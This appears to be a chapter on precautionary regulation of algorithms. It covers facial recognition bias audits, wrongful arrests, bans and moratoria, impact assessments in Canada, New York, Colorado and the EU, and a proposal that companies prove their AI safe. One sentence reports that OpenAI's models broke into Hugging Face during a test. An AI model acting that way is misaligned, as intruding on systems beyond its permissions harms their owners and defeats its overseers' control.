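A company that published only the bottom row could claim about 90 per cent accuracy for a product that failed on a third of darker-skinned women. Poor photographs did not explain the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru also tested the South African members separately, because their portraits were consistent, and the software still did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of 24 to 36 per cent. A follow-up audit in January 2019 found that all three companies had improved, but that Amazon's software, which the first audit had not covered, misidentified the sex of about 31 per cent of darker-skinned women.

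The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then tested 189 facial recognition algorithms on 18.27 million photographs from mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), who reported the results in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, complained that people had widely cited the research on gender classification as evidence against the technology, although that research had not examined facial recognition. *Recognizing the Threats* (2021), from the Center for Democracy & Technology, still repeated the mistake, giving 34.7 per cent as an error rate for "detecting the faces" of darker-skinned women.

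NIST found that the rate of false matches, in which an algorithm matches photographs of two different people, often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In American mugshots the rate was highest for American Indians, and higher for Black and Asian people than for white people. The rate of missed matches varied much less. Several algorithms from China had low false-match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs matter. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reported that NIST found more false matches for Black women in database searches. But the search algorithms with no detectable differences between groups were also among the most accurate, so the bias is not inherent in the technology.

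The Security Industry Association (2020), which represents makers of these products, stressed that false-match rates could stay below 1 per cent despite the differences. Rates that low can still produce many false matches when police search a large database. Suppose a database holds 250,000 faces and one comparison in 100,000 produces a false match. A search for someone who is not in the database will return two or three strangers on average. If the rate for one group is ten times higher, it will return 25. Some of the best algorithms avoid this by keeping false matches steady as the database grows.

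Many police searches use no cut-off, so the software returns a fixed number of faces, perhaps 50, however poor the resemblance, and an officer chooses among them. Grother and colleagues considered differences in false-match rates immaterial in such searches, because the software always returns candidates and the result depends on the person reviewing them. They cited evidence that people are bad at comparing faces in this way. They also used no images from video surveillance, the source of many police photographs. Neither study therefore measured how often police arrest the wrong person.

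### What San Francisco knew in May 2019

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–1 to ban city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. VentureBeat reported that supporters cited the audits of commercial software and China's use of surveillance. The vote came seven months before NIST's report, and before any American was publicly known to have been wrongly arrested because of a face match.

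In 2018 the ACLU had run photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's software, which wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. On average, 96 per cent of the alerts in eight London police trials had been wrong. Researchers at Georgetown University had just shown that New York detectives sometimes searched with a photograph of a celebrity who resembled the suspect.

In April 2019, a Black teenager sued Apple, saying that facial recognition in its shops had wrongly identified him as a thief and led to his arrest. Apple denied using the technology there. *Buolamwini Testimony in Support of S.1385 and H. 1538 Moratorium* (Buolamwini, 2019) and *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker* (Whittaker, 2020) both said that facial recognition had caused the arrest, although this was only an allegation.

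San Francisco's ban was therefore partly anticipatory. The supervisors inferred from tests, foreign police trials and careless practice elsewhere that the same problems would occur in their city. This was harm-based precaution, and their inference was good. In February 2019, three months before the vote, police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, had arrested Nijeer Parks after a false match, but newspapers did not report his case until December 2020.

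A city that waited for a documented American case of harm before banning facial recognition could not have acted until June 2020, when the press reported on Robert Williams. Detroit police had arrested him that January over watches stolen from a shop and held him for about 30 hours. Waiting for documented harm is an especially weak rule here because the police hold the records that would show it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 815*, police in several places did not tell defendants they had used a face match, and some people never knew it had led to their arrest.

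### The wrongful arrests

CDT counted three known wrongful arrests in October 2021. By January 2025 there were eight, according to a Washington Post figure repeated in the OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025). Yu and Wessler listed 14 in April 2026, and the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) gave 15 in June. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* quotes Clare Garvie of the Policing Project as saying there were at least 16 by late September.

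These figures count only the cases that have come to light, so they can't show whether the mistakes are becoming more frequent. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail in 2021 over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited, and the ACLU added her to its list only in 2026. Nobody knows how many searches American police run, so nobody can calculate an error rate. Police also dispute some of the cases. Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics* quotes a New York police spokesman who denied that his department had made any false arrest based on a match.

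The same article put the count at ten in August 2025 and said that nine of the ten people were Black. Several of the people added since then are white. These figures do not prove that the software caused the racial imbalance. Even an unbiased algorithm could produce it, because mugshot databases contain a disproportionate number of Black people and police may run more searches on Black suspects.

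The cases show how a search leads to an arrest. The software is designed to find lookalikes. Police then put the lookalike's photograph in a line-up with people who resemble the suspect less, and the witness picks the lookalike. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the arrests to such line-ups.

In December 2020, attackers left a security guard in St Louis County with a brain injury and little memory of the assault. Police searched a mugshot database with a blurred image of a man in a hood and a medical mask, then showed the guard six photographs. The guard leaned towards someone else before choosing Christopher Gatlin, after an officer encouraged him to consider details such as complexion, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit*. Gatlin spent about 17 months in jail before a judge threw out the identification.

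Written policies have often failed to prevent arrests based on a face recognition match alone. In Florence, Kentucky, police rules allowed officers to treat a match only as a lead, but a detective allegedly relied on one to arrest Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit go ahead in November 2026. He held that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and refused at this stage to give the detective qualified immunity, which often protects officials from paying damages.

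Some police do follow the rule. Detectives in West Fargo, North Dakota, saw a match that pointed to Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, and declined to seek charges because nothing else supported it. She alleges in her lawsuit that police in neighbouring Fargo used the same match to get a warrant. She spent more than five months in jail.

### Two reasons to stop

Critics gave two reasons for halting facial recognition. One was that the software made too many mistakes and police lacked adequate rules for using it. The other was that it would be dangerous even if it worked perfectly.

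Some critics supported a moratorium to allow time for testing or regulation. Mutale Nkonde, then a fellow at Data & Society, wanted time to talk to the industry and test the algorithms, which she thought would create "a grounded legal argument for a ban". She doubted that companies would put resources into a product that had no market. Garvie, then at Georgetown, had argued in 2016 for regulating police use, but by 2019 she wanted a national moratorium because police had kept using the technology without rules. She would lift it only after mandatory accuracy tests, court oversight and minimum standards for photographs were in place. Buolamwini asked Massachusetts to halt government use "unless and until" it had suitable regulation.

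Brian Hofer, who helped to write San Francisco's ordinance, gave the second reason. He expected the software to become more accurate, and said that was his "greater concern", because the result would be perfect surveillance. He accepted that it might help to catch murderers and kidnappers, but thought that police would not stop there. He also worried that lawsuits over facial recognition could bankrupt Oakland, where he chaired the privacy commission. The city's police had spent 16 years under federal supervision for racial profiling.

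Whittaker's 2020 testimony combined the two reasons. She asked for a halt until researchers had fully studied the risks and lawmakers had written adequate rules. Passing an accuracy test would not meet these conditions. She argued that better accuracy would not stop employers, landlords and police from using the technology against people with less power, and that weak technical standards could let companies certify a harmful product as safe.

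CDT joined more than 40 other organisations in a 2021 statement that listed six concerns about police use of facial recognition. Only one was about biased and inaccurate algorithms. The other five would remain even if the algorithms were perfect: over-policing of Black and Brown communities "regardless of technical accuracy", loss of privacy, fear of attending protests, secrecy towards defendants, and the use of photographs without consent.

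A moratorium puts the burden of proof on police and their suppliers, who can end it by showing that the software is accurate and the rules are adequate. They can't end a permanent ban this way, because its supporters object to what even an accurate system would do. Supporters of a moratorium need evidence of error, which existed in 2019, while supporters of a ban need evidence that police would misuse a working system. Hofer's side could cite documented abuses in China, which tracked a Muslim minority, and in Baltimore, where police used face recognition on protesters in 2015, but they would need a further argument to show that San Francisco would also misuse it.

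The Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, a federal bill, tried to accommodate supporters of both bans and moratoria. It would have stopped federal use until Congress passed five kinds of safeguard, including audits of accuracy across sex, skin colour and age, and protections for privacy, free speech and racial equality. CDT admitted that some of its allies thought such rules were impossible to write, so for them the moratorium would have amounted to a ban. Congress did not pass the bill.

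### The case against a long halt

In early 2020 the press reported that the European Commission was considering a ban of three to five years on facial recognition in public places. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, called this a "blunt instrument" in *The Problem With the EU's Moratorium on Face Recognition*. He agreed that the technology was open to misuse, but argued that five years was too long in such a fast-moving field and that Europe might end up licensing its software from American and Chinese companies. Hard problems remained, such as following a person from one camera to the next.

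His objection is weaker against a short moratorium that ends when police meet its conditions. Press reports of the draft also mentioned an exception for research, though companies may invest less in research if they can't sell the results. Someone with Hofer's view would see Ng's list of unsolved problems as reasons to act soon, since Hofer feared software that follows people from camera to camera. The Commission dropped the idea of a ban within weeks.

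American opponents of bans stressed the technology's benefits to police. Daniel Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, said that San Francisco would end up like Cuba, where people still drive cars from the 1950s. Chad Steelberg, whose company Veritone sold the software to police, argued that it would clear innocent suspects and that humans were "the most biased systems on this planet".

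The two sides still agreed on much. Like Garvie, Castro wanted audits and minimum standards for photographs. Steelberg, like Garvie and Hofer, opposed real-time scanning of people who had committed no crime.

### What became of the halts

| Measure | Kind | What became of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco and other city bans, from 2019 | Ban | Most remain; some officers asked other forces to search for them |
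| California, police body cameras, 2020 | Three-year moratorium | Expired at the start of 2023 |
| IBM, Microsoft and Amazon, 2020 | Voluntary pauses | Amazon's remained in its terms in 2026 |
| New Orleans, 2020 | Ban | Loosened in 2022 |
| Virginia, local police, 2021 | Halt until the legislature authorised use | Replaced by rules in 2022 |
| Detroit, 2024 | Court settlement limiting use | Still in effect in 2026 |
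| European Union, live police use, 2025 | Ban with exceptions | Applies across the Union |

City bans have lasted best, partly because they have no end date. Repealing a ban takes a majority, while a moratorium with an end date expires unless a majority votes to extend it. California's moratorium expired even though the state had not written lasting rules for body cameras. Many of the city bans also disrupted little at first, because few police departments in those cities relied on the technology. San Francisco's police had stopped testing it about two years before the city voted on its ban.

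The New Orleans city council banned facial recognition in December 2020, then allowed searches in violent crime cases in July 2022, after murders had risen sharply. Police there also got around the remaining limits on live scanning. In 2025 the Washington Post reported that a private camera network had been sending officers live alerts when it recognised a wanted person, and the police chief suspended the alerts. In 2024 the newspaper had reported that officers in San Francisco and Austin, both cities with bans, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

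Virginia ended its halt roughly as supporters of a moratorium would want, by replacing it with rules. In 2021 the state barred local police from using the software without the legislature's approval. A year later it allowed them to use algorithms that scored at least 98 per cent for true matches in NIST's tests, with little variation between groups. But this score measures how often the software finds the right person when that person is in the database. In the known wrongful arrests, the software usually suggested the wrong person. Virginia's more useful safeguard bars police from using a match to establish the grounds for an arrest warrant.

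Robert Williams's settlement with Detroit works in a similar way. The city's police may still run facial recognition searches, but they may no longer seek a warrant based only on a match and a photo line-up. Indiana has passed a similar law. These restrictions address the most common cause in the known cases, but not Hofer's worry. They now count as prevention rather than precaution, because the harm and its mechanism are both established.

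The companies announced their pauses in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd and about two weeks before Williams's arrest became public. IBM withdrew its general-purpose facial recognition software. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until there was a national law governing it. Amazon paused for a year, then extended the pause indefinitely. In August 2026, Amazon told Biometric Update that its terms still barred police from using face comparison in criminal investigations.

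Gatlin alleges that the St Louis search that led to his arrest used Amazon's software after the pause began. Amazon says it does not know how the police used its product, because it doesn't look at customers' data without their agreement. Other suppliers stayed in the market. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that Clearview AI was still processing billions of people's faces without consent to help police. Clearview's software pointed to Lipps five years later.

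### Live recognition in Europe

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, forbids police to use real-time facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a sentence of at least four years. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance, and a country that wants the exceptions must pass its own law.

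The European Parliament had voted for a ban without these exceptions in 2023, but national governments negotiated them back in. Searching recorded footage afterwards is legal under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, and most of the known American arrests began this way. Article 5 does ban collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet, which is how Clearview built its database.

Britain, which is outside the European Union, has expanded its use of facial recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The court also held that the force should have taken reasonable steps to check the software for bias, a duty critics had wanted the police to bear, though it did not find that the software was biased. British forces then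 revised their policies and used the technology more. In 2025 the government paid for ten more vans with cameras, and in February 2026 the Border Force scanned thousands of passengers on the Dublin–Holyhead ferry route, according to *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes*, from INCLO, a network of civil liberties groups.

London's Metropolitan Police reported that it scanned about 3.1 million faces and made 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. It counted ten false alerts out of roughly 2,000, a much lower rate than in the trials that alarmed critics in 2019. Eight of the ten involved Black people, though ten cases are too few to measure a bias. On these figures, the argument from error is much weaker in London, but Hofer's argument is more pressing because the police now scan more than 3,000 faces for every arrest.

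Live scanning has also grown in the United States, often where city bans don't apply. Since 2025 federal immigration agents have used a phone app that compares photographs taken in the street with government databases. In Reno, Nevada, a casino's system led police to arrest Jason Killinger in 2023 by mistaking him for a man the casino had barred. The casino's security director put false alerts at about 10 per cent, but a former guard put them at up to half, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*.

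Laws on police use of facial recognition do not cover private uses, such as a casino's cameras. EFF wants an outright ban on government use, but it opposed Portland's additional ban on private use in places open to the public because that ban would stop people from using the software to demonstrate its dangers. For private use, it prefers laws that require a person's written consent. The Federal Trade Commission used existing consumer law to bar the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years.

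### Measuring the effect

Nobody appears to have measured the effect of the bans. Police in cities with bans made none of the 14 wrongful arrests on the ACLU's list. However, if places with bans held a twentieth of the American population, fewer than one of the 14 would be expected there even if the bans had no effect. The bans may well have prevented wrongful arrests, but the known cases are too few to show it.

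Studies of cities that adopted the technology have produced mixed results. In 2022 the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues linked police use of facial recognition to wider racial gaps in arrests. In 2024 they compared 268 cities that had adopted it at different times, or not at all, between 1997 and 2020. They found lower rates of murder and other serious violence after adoption, with no wider racial gap in arrests for violence. Neither study isolates the software's effect, because cities that buy it may also hire more detectives or change their tactics. If the technology does reduce murders, a ban would lead to more deaths, and a council would have to weigh those deaths against wrongful arrests, which nobody has fully counted.

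## Impact assessments before a system is used

A city council's ban on facial recognition covers one technology. Some critics also want a say over automated systems that nobody has complained about yet, and have proposed the algorithmic impact assessment, a structured study of whom a system may harm, made before or during its use.

### The environmental model

The idea of impact assessments comes from the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. Before a US federal agency builds a dam, it must publish a statement of the likely environmental effects and the alternatives, including doing nothing, and respond to public comments. The agency may then build the dam anyway. In 1989 the US Supreme Court held that the act forbids uninformed decisions but not unwise ones.

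In February 2018 the AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018) urged a New York City task force to apply the same approach to city agencies' algorithms. Two months later Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), including Whittaker, published the full proposal under the same title. Before using an automated system, an agency would have to describe its purpose and reach, assess it for errors, bias and harm to particular communities, and plan how outside researchers could examine it. The public would then comment, and people could challenge a poor assessment or a harmful use that the agency had failed to correct.

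Reisman and colleagues wanted all this to happen before the agency signed a contract, when elected officials could still "push back against deployment before potential harms can occur". They also wanted the duty to cover systems that agencies used without buying them. Palantir, a data analysis company, had given the New Orleans police its software for free, which made it less visible to the city council. After journalists reported the arrangement in 2018, the mayor's office did not renew it.

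They had modest hopes for impact assessments. They accepted that environmental statements had not solved environmental problems, but thought the statements had made agencies more sensitive to the environment and had informed the public. They also argued that European data protection law, which already required assessments of risky uses of personal data, was not enough. It covered companies as well as governments, but did not require them to share the results with the public or let outside researchers check the results.

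Bills called the Algorithmic Accountability Act, first introduced in Congress in 2019, would have extended the duty to assess impacts to large American companies, under rules written by the Federal Trade Commission. The bills follow the environmental model less closely. The 2019 bill let each company decide whether to publish its assessments, so it lacked the public scrutiny that AI Now had borrowed from environmental law. Congress has not passed any version.

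### Canada's questionnaire

Canada made impact assessments compulsory for its federal departments. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the government launched its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in March 2019 and has required new systems to comply since April 2020. The directive covers software that makes decisions about people's rights or interests, such as who receives a benefit or a permit, and software that only advises the officer who decides.

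The department that wants the system fills in the assessment. The responsible official is usually an assistant deputy minister, a senior civil servant in charge of the programme. The May 2026 version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* recommends a team with expertise in the service, the data and the design. The team completes an online questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch. The department publishes the final results and must update them on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

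Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation (what the department is doing to reduce the risk), worth up to 77. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the previous year's wording. Officials had to state whether they had considered a process without automation and what would happen if they did not deploy the system. They rated its possible effects on people's rights, health and finances, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", and estimated how long the effects could last and whether anyone could reverse them. They also rated how badly being "wrongfully included or overlooked" could affect people, which covers both false alarms and missed harms. If they had not consulted the people most affected, they had to explain why.

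Suppose a department wants software that flags disability benefit claims as possible fraud, and an officer then decides whether to stop the payments. The maximum scores in the table are official, and the last column is invented.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Invented system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 6 |
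| Impact | 20 | 52 | 34 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 26 |
| **Raw impact score** | 65 | 169 | 96 |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 | 56 |
| **Mitigation score** | 41 | 77 | 62 |

The raw impact score is 96 out of 169, or 57 per cent. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points may deduct 15 per cent from its raw score. Here the department earned 62 of 77 mitigation points, or 80.5 per cent, so its score falls to 96 × 0.85 = 81.6, which is 48 per cent of 169. That moves the system from Level III to Level II.

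The level determines what the department must do next. The table lists the main requirements from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, transparency and the accountability of senior officials.

| Level | Score | Typical effects | Expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
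| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | None | Software may decide alone | None |
| II | 26–50% | Probably reversible, short-term | At least one expert | Software may decide alone | None |
| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse, ongoing | At least one expert | A person | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible, perpetual | At least two experts | A person | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

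In the invented case, the deduction means the directive no longer requires the head of the department to approve the system or a person to make the final decision. The department would still have to update its assessment if it removed the officer.

### What the score rewards

The deduction is all or nothing, so with 61 mitigation points instead of 62, the invented system would have stayed at Level III, as if the department had taken no precautions. A team that is one point short has a strong reason to look again at its answers.

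The weights are also odd, since questions about data can add 55 points, more than the 52 for the system's impact on people. If a system got the worst possible score for both its decision and its impact but no points in any other area, it would have 60 points, or 36 per cent, and be at Level II. No real system would score zero everywhere else, but the example shows how much the result depends on things other than harm to the people affected. The tool's designers found scoring difficult from the start. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a 2018 paper about the tool, called it "our greatest challenge".

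The government tells officials who don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. For mitigation questions this is strict, because an uncertain department gets no credit. For risk questions it runs against the precautionary principle, because an unknown risk is scored as a low one. A precautionary rule would score it as high, or at least require the team to find out. The 2025 wording does let officials answer "unsure" to some questions, such as whether the training data represents the people the system will assess, and those who do must explain why.

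The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps with employment insurance work gave it a low raw score of 30 under an earlier version of the questionnaire. That put the system at Level I, so the directive required no expert review and no notice to claimants. This may be right for software that only helps to organise the workload, but outsiders can judge that only from the department's own description.

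Departments were slow to comply at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported, citing the Globe and Mail, that the government had received only one assessment, from the Treasury Board itself. In 2024, five years after the launch, officials reviewing the directive still listed monitoring its implementation as an improvement to make and proposed that departments report on their own compliance, according to the Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*. Without such reports, nobody can say what share of the systems that need an assessment have one.

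### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has a narrower law that also applies to private companies. Since July 2023, employers have been allowed to use certain automated tools to screen applicants or choose people for promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Before using the tool, employers must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates.

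The auditor looks for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a legally protected group. The employer must then justify the practice. If a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But the city's law does not set a minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool.

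The ratios can also mislead because an audit may leave out applicants who have not stated their sex or race. A tool with acceptable ratios for everyone else could fall below 0.8 if they were included.

*Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, found that most of the employers it checked had posted no audit. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether they do any of these. A missing audit may therefore mean that an employer broke the law, that it uses no such tool, or that it uses one but says its recruiters give the score no more weight than an interview.

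In December 2025, New York's state comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" after examining two years of it, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 posted audits and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same 32. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

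Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law still led some employers to stop using hiring tools, even though nobody was enforcing it. Whether applicants benefited depends on what replaced the tools. A recruiter working alone may be just as biased as the software, and no law requires annual audits of recruiters.

### Colorado and the European Union

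Colorado's 2024 AI act would have gone much further. It would have required companies that develop or use AI for important decisions, including those about jobs, loans, housing and health care, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies using such systems would also have had to assess the systems' impact every year. The legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026, but it never took effect because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May (Morrison Foerster, *Colorado Hits Reset*, 2026).

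Colorado's replacement law dropped the duty of care and the impact assessments. Companies must tell people about the automated tools they use, explain unfavourable decisions, correct wrong data and offer a human review on request, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). These rights help people the software has already rejected, but they don't require anyone to find out beforehand whom it is likely to reject. An applicant who sees only their own rejection can't tell whether the tool turns away a whole group.

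Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation. Colorado also faced direct pressure from President Trump, whose December 2025 executive order against state AI laws named Colorado's, and from xAI, which sued the state with the federal government's support, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. The new law should take effect on 1 January 2027, but a court has suspended its enforcement until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, LawFuel reports.

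The European Union has postponed its assessments too. Article 27 of its AI Act requires public bodies and some companies, such as those that use AI to judge credit or price life and health insurance, to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. They must identify the groups it may harm, say what they will do if the harm occurs, and notify a national authority. This requirement was due to take effect in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives two new dates for high-risk systems, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into products such as machinery, so most rights assessments should begin in December 2027.

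Colorado's experience is evidence that a broad duty to assess is politically fragile. It doesn't show whether assessments prevent harm, because no company ever had to write one under the act. The European duty is equally untested. New York's law has been in force for three years, but enforcement was too weak to make it a fair test.

### Self-assessment and the choice of impacts

In most of these schemes, the organisation that wants the system also judges it. A Canadian team that has spent a year on a project must decide whether its effects are "moderate" or "high", and that rating may determine whether the team's superiors have to approve the project. The department also selects its own outside expert reviewers. New York requires an independent auditor, but employers decide whether the requirement applies to them.

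Reisman and colleagues had tried to guard against this with public comments, outside researchers and a right to challenge a bad assessment. Canada kept publication and some expert review, but consulting the people affected only earns a department points in its assessment. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, by Madeleine Clare Elish and others at Data & Society, treats an assessment mainly as a way to make one party accountable to another. By that standard, filling in and publishing a form is not enough unless somebody reads it and can make the department respond.

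Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), also at Data & Society, argued in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that institutions define impacts in terms they can measure and manage, which may differ from the harms people actually suffer. Audits under New York's law, for example, calculate selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, so they would not show that a tool rejects nearly every disabled applicant. Similarly, a study of exhaust fumes from xAI's turbines in Southaven would not measure the noise that keeps residents awake.

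This is a good reason to let affected people help choose the measures, which the 1991 environmental justice delegates also wanted. It is a weaker reason to abandon assessment, because any other safety rule also has to define the harm it covers, and a published definition at least lets outsiders see what the assessor left out.

### Harms that nobody foresees

Christian Sandvig, who studies algorithms at the University of Michigan, doubted that assessors could foresee enough of the harms. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, available on openparliament.ca, he divided the harms of algorithms into those people can foresee and those they can't, and said he feared the second group was "quite large". He noted that many scandals involved results nobody would have wanted, but acknowledged that an assessment might have made some of the developers think more carefully.

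The Canadian government partly agrees. It accepts in its guidance that the risks of automated decisions are hard to anticipate fully during development, so it requires departments to review their assessments after launch. These reviews can limit a harm only after some people have suffered it.

Sandvig concludes too quickly that because nobody wanted a result, nobody could have foreseen it. Michigan's officials presumably did not want their fraud program to accuse innocent people, but a small trial on old claims would probably have exposed the problem. A questionnaire alone might have missed it, because the error lay in how the program averaged earnings. Canada's directive requires departments to prepare tests for unfair results before launch, which may protect people better than the score does.

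His objection is stronger for harms without a close precedent. Assessors work from lists of past problems, and even careful lists have gaps. DeepMind's, for example, omitted sexual deepfakes. An assessment therefore suits harm-based precaution, but would probably help little against a disaster unlike anything on the list.

### Whether a study is a precaution

An assessment can be precautionary even if it can't stop a system, because the duty to assess applies before anyone has evidence against that particular system. A study, like the trial that Michigan never ran, needs little evidence to justify it, since a false alarm wastes only a few weeks of staff time. Refusing a system needs better evidence because it could deprive the public of all the system's benefits, so a sensible scheme would study many systems and stop only a few of them.

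If nobody can stop a system because of what an impact assessment finds, the assessment adds to what people know but makes harm no less likely. AI Now's proposal put the assessment before the contract, while a city council could still refuse to pay. This was a mild form of precaution. The agency had to look for harm and explain what it found, but unlike a drug company that wants to sell a medicine, it did not have to prove the system safe.

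New York's law stops an employer from using a system that has not been audited, but not from using one whose audit shows severe bias. In effect it is closer to a warning to job applicants, who can do little in response except apply elsewhere.

Canada's scheme comes closest to a real check, because the head of the department can refuse a Level III system and ministers can refuse one at Level IV. But the ministers belong to the government that wants to use the system, and few systems are likely to reach Level IV. That level begins at about 130 points out of 169, and a department that earns the mitigation deduction would need a raw score of about 150 to reach it.

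## Making companies prove their systems are not harmful

Canadian departments must look for harm and publish what they find, but they don't have to prove that a system is safe. In August 2023, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC proposed requiring companies to prove this in their "Zero Trust AI Governance" framework. They published it the day before a hacking convention in Las Vegas was due to host a public test of AI models, which the companies had agreed to at the White House's urging. The groups thought such voluntary steps were no substitute for law. CyberScoop's *Tech advocacy groups want a zero-trust framework to protect the public* quotes EPIC's Ben Winters, who co-wrote the framework and wanted companies to carry "the burden of proving their products are safe".

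Under the framework's three principles, governments should enforce existing laws, ban some uses and business practices outright, and make companies "prove their systems are not harmful" at each phase of a system's life.

### Drug approval as a guide

The groups modeled the third principle on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a prescription drug before a company may market it. About one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials is approved.

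| Drug approval | The groups' counterpart for AI |
| --- | --- |
| Laboratory and animal tests | Documents showing how the company looks for "reasonably foreseeable harms" and would reduce them |
| Permission to test on people, then three phases of trials | Tests suited to the type of system; no permission to begin testing |
| Review of safety and effectiveness for the intended use | Evidence that the system obeys the law and works as advertised; regulators may ask for more before approval |
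| Label and disclosure of side effects | Notice to users; public documents in a federal database |
| Monitoring after sale; a new application for significant changes | Annual impact assessments and reports of serious risks; no rule for updates |

The tests would be different for a tool that spots early signs of disease, a program that screens job applicants and a large language model, for example. All three would have to meet the principles in the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which include privacy and access to a human alternative.

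These duties require less than the principle, because a company can list foreseeable harms and propose remedies "where that is possible" without proving its system harmless. Meeting them would be similar to filling in Canada's questionnaire, except that an outside regulator would judge the answers.

A drug company needs permission before its first trial on people because the trial itself can hurt someone. Some AI tests can also hurt people. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, which a rule about releases would not have covered. The words "each phase" would cover it, but the groups don't say what a company must prove before it starts training or testing.

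The groups wrote that they were "not necessarily" calling for an "FDA for AI", because AI rules must move faster and be more flexible. But someone would have to grant the approval they describe. The FDA already approves medical devices that contain AI, but no American agency has that power over a general-purpose chatbot. The third principle therefore requires either a new agency or new powers for an existing one, and the groups did not choose between them.

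### Harms felt, foreseen and predicted by the makers

The groups cited both documented and possible harms. In the press release from Accountable Tech (2023), Winters stressed harms that "are happening right now", while Jesse Lehrich, a co-founder of Accountable Tech, warned of what opaque systems "could unleash". The framework mentions a man's suicide and a hypothetical chatbot that supplies a deadly recipe, as well as slower threats such as large-scale job losses. The duty to identify foreseeable harms is precautionary because it would apply before a product had hurt anyone.

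The groups also used the companies' own warnings. To explain why drug approval was a useful comparison, they wrote that advanced AI could do widespread harm soon, "according to their makers", and that it carried "existential risk in the longer term". Elsewhere they accused industry leaders of having "played up" extinction to delay accountability.

The two passages fit together if the groups were arguing from the companies' premises. An executive who believes his own warnings can hardly object to strict rules, and one who doesn't has given the public a reason not to trust him. The groups could therefore reach their conclusion without deciding whether the danger was real. But this reasoning works only against people who have issued such warnings. To demand proof from the maker of a CV scanner, the groups needed the evidence of present harm.

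### Compared with Wingspread

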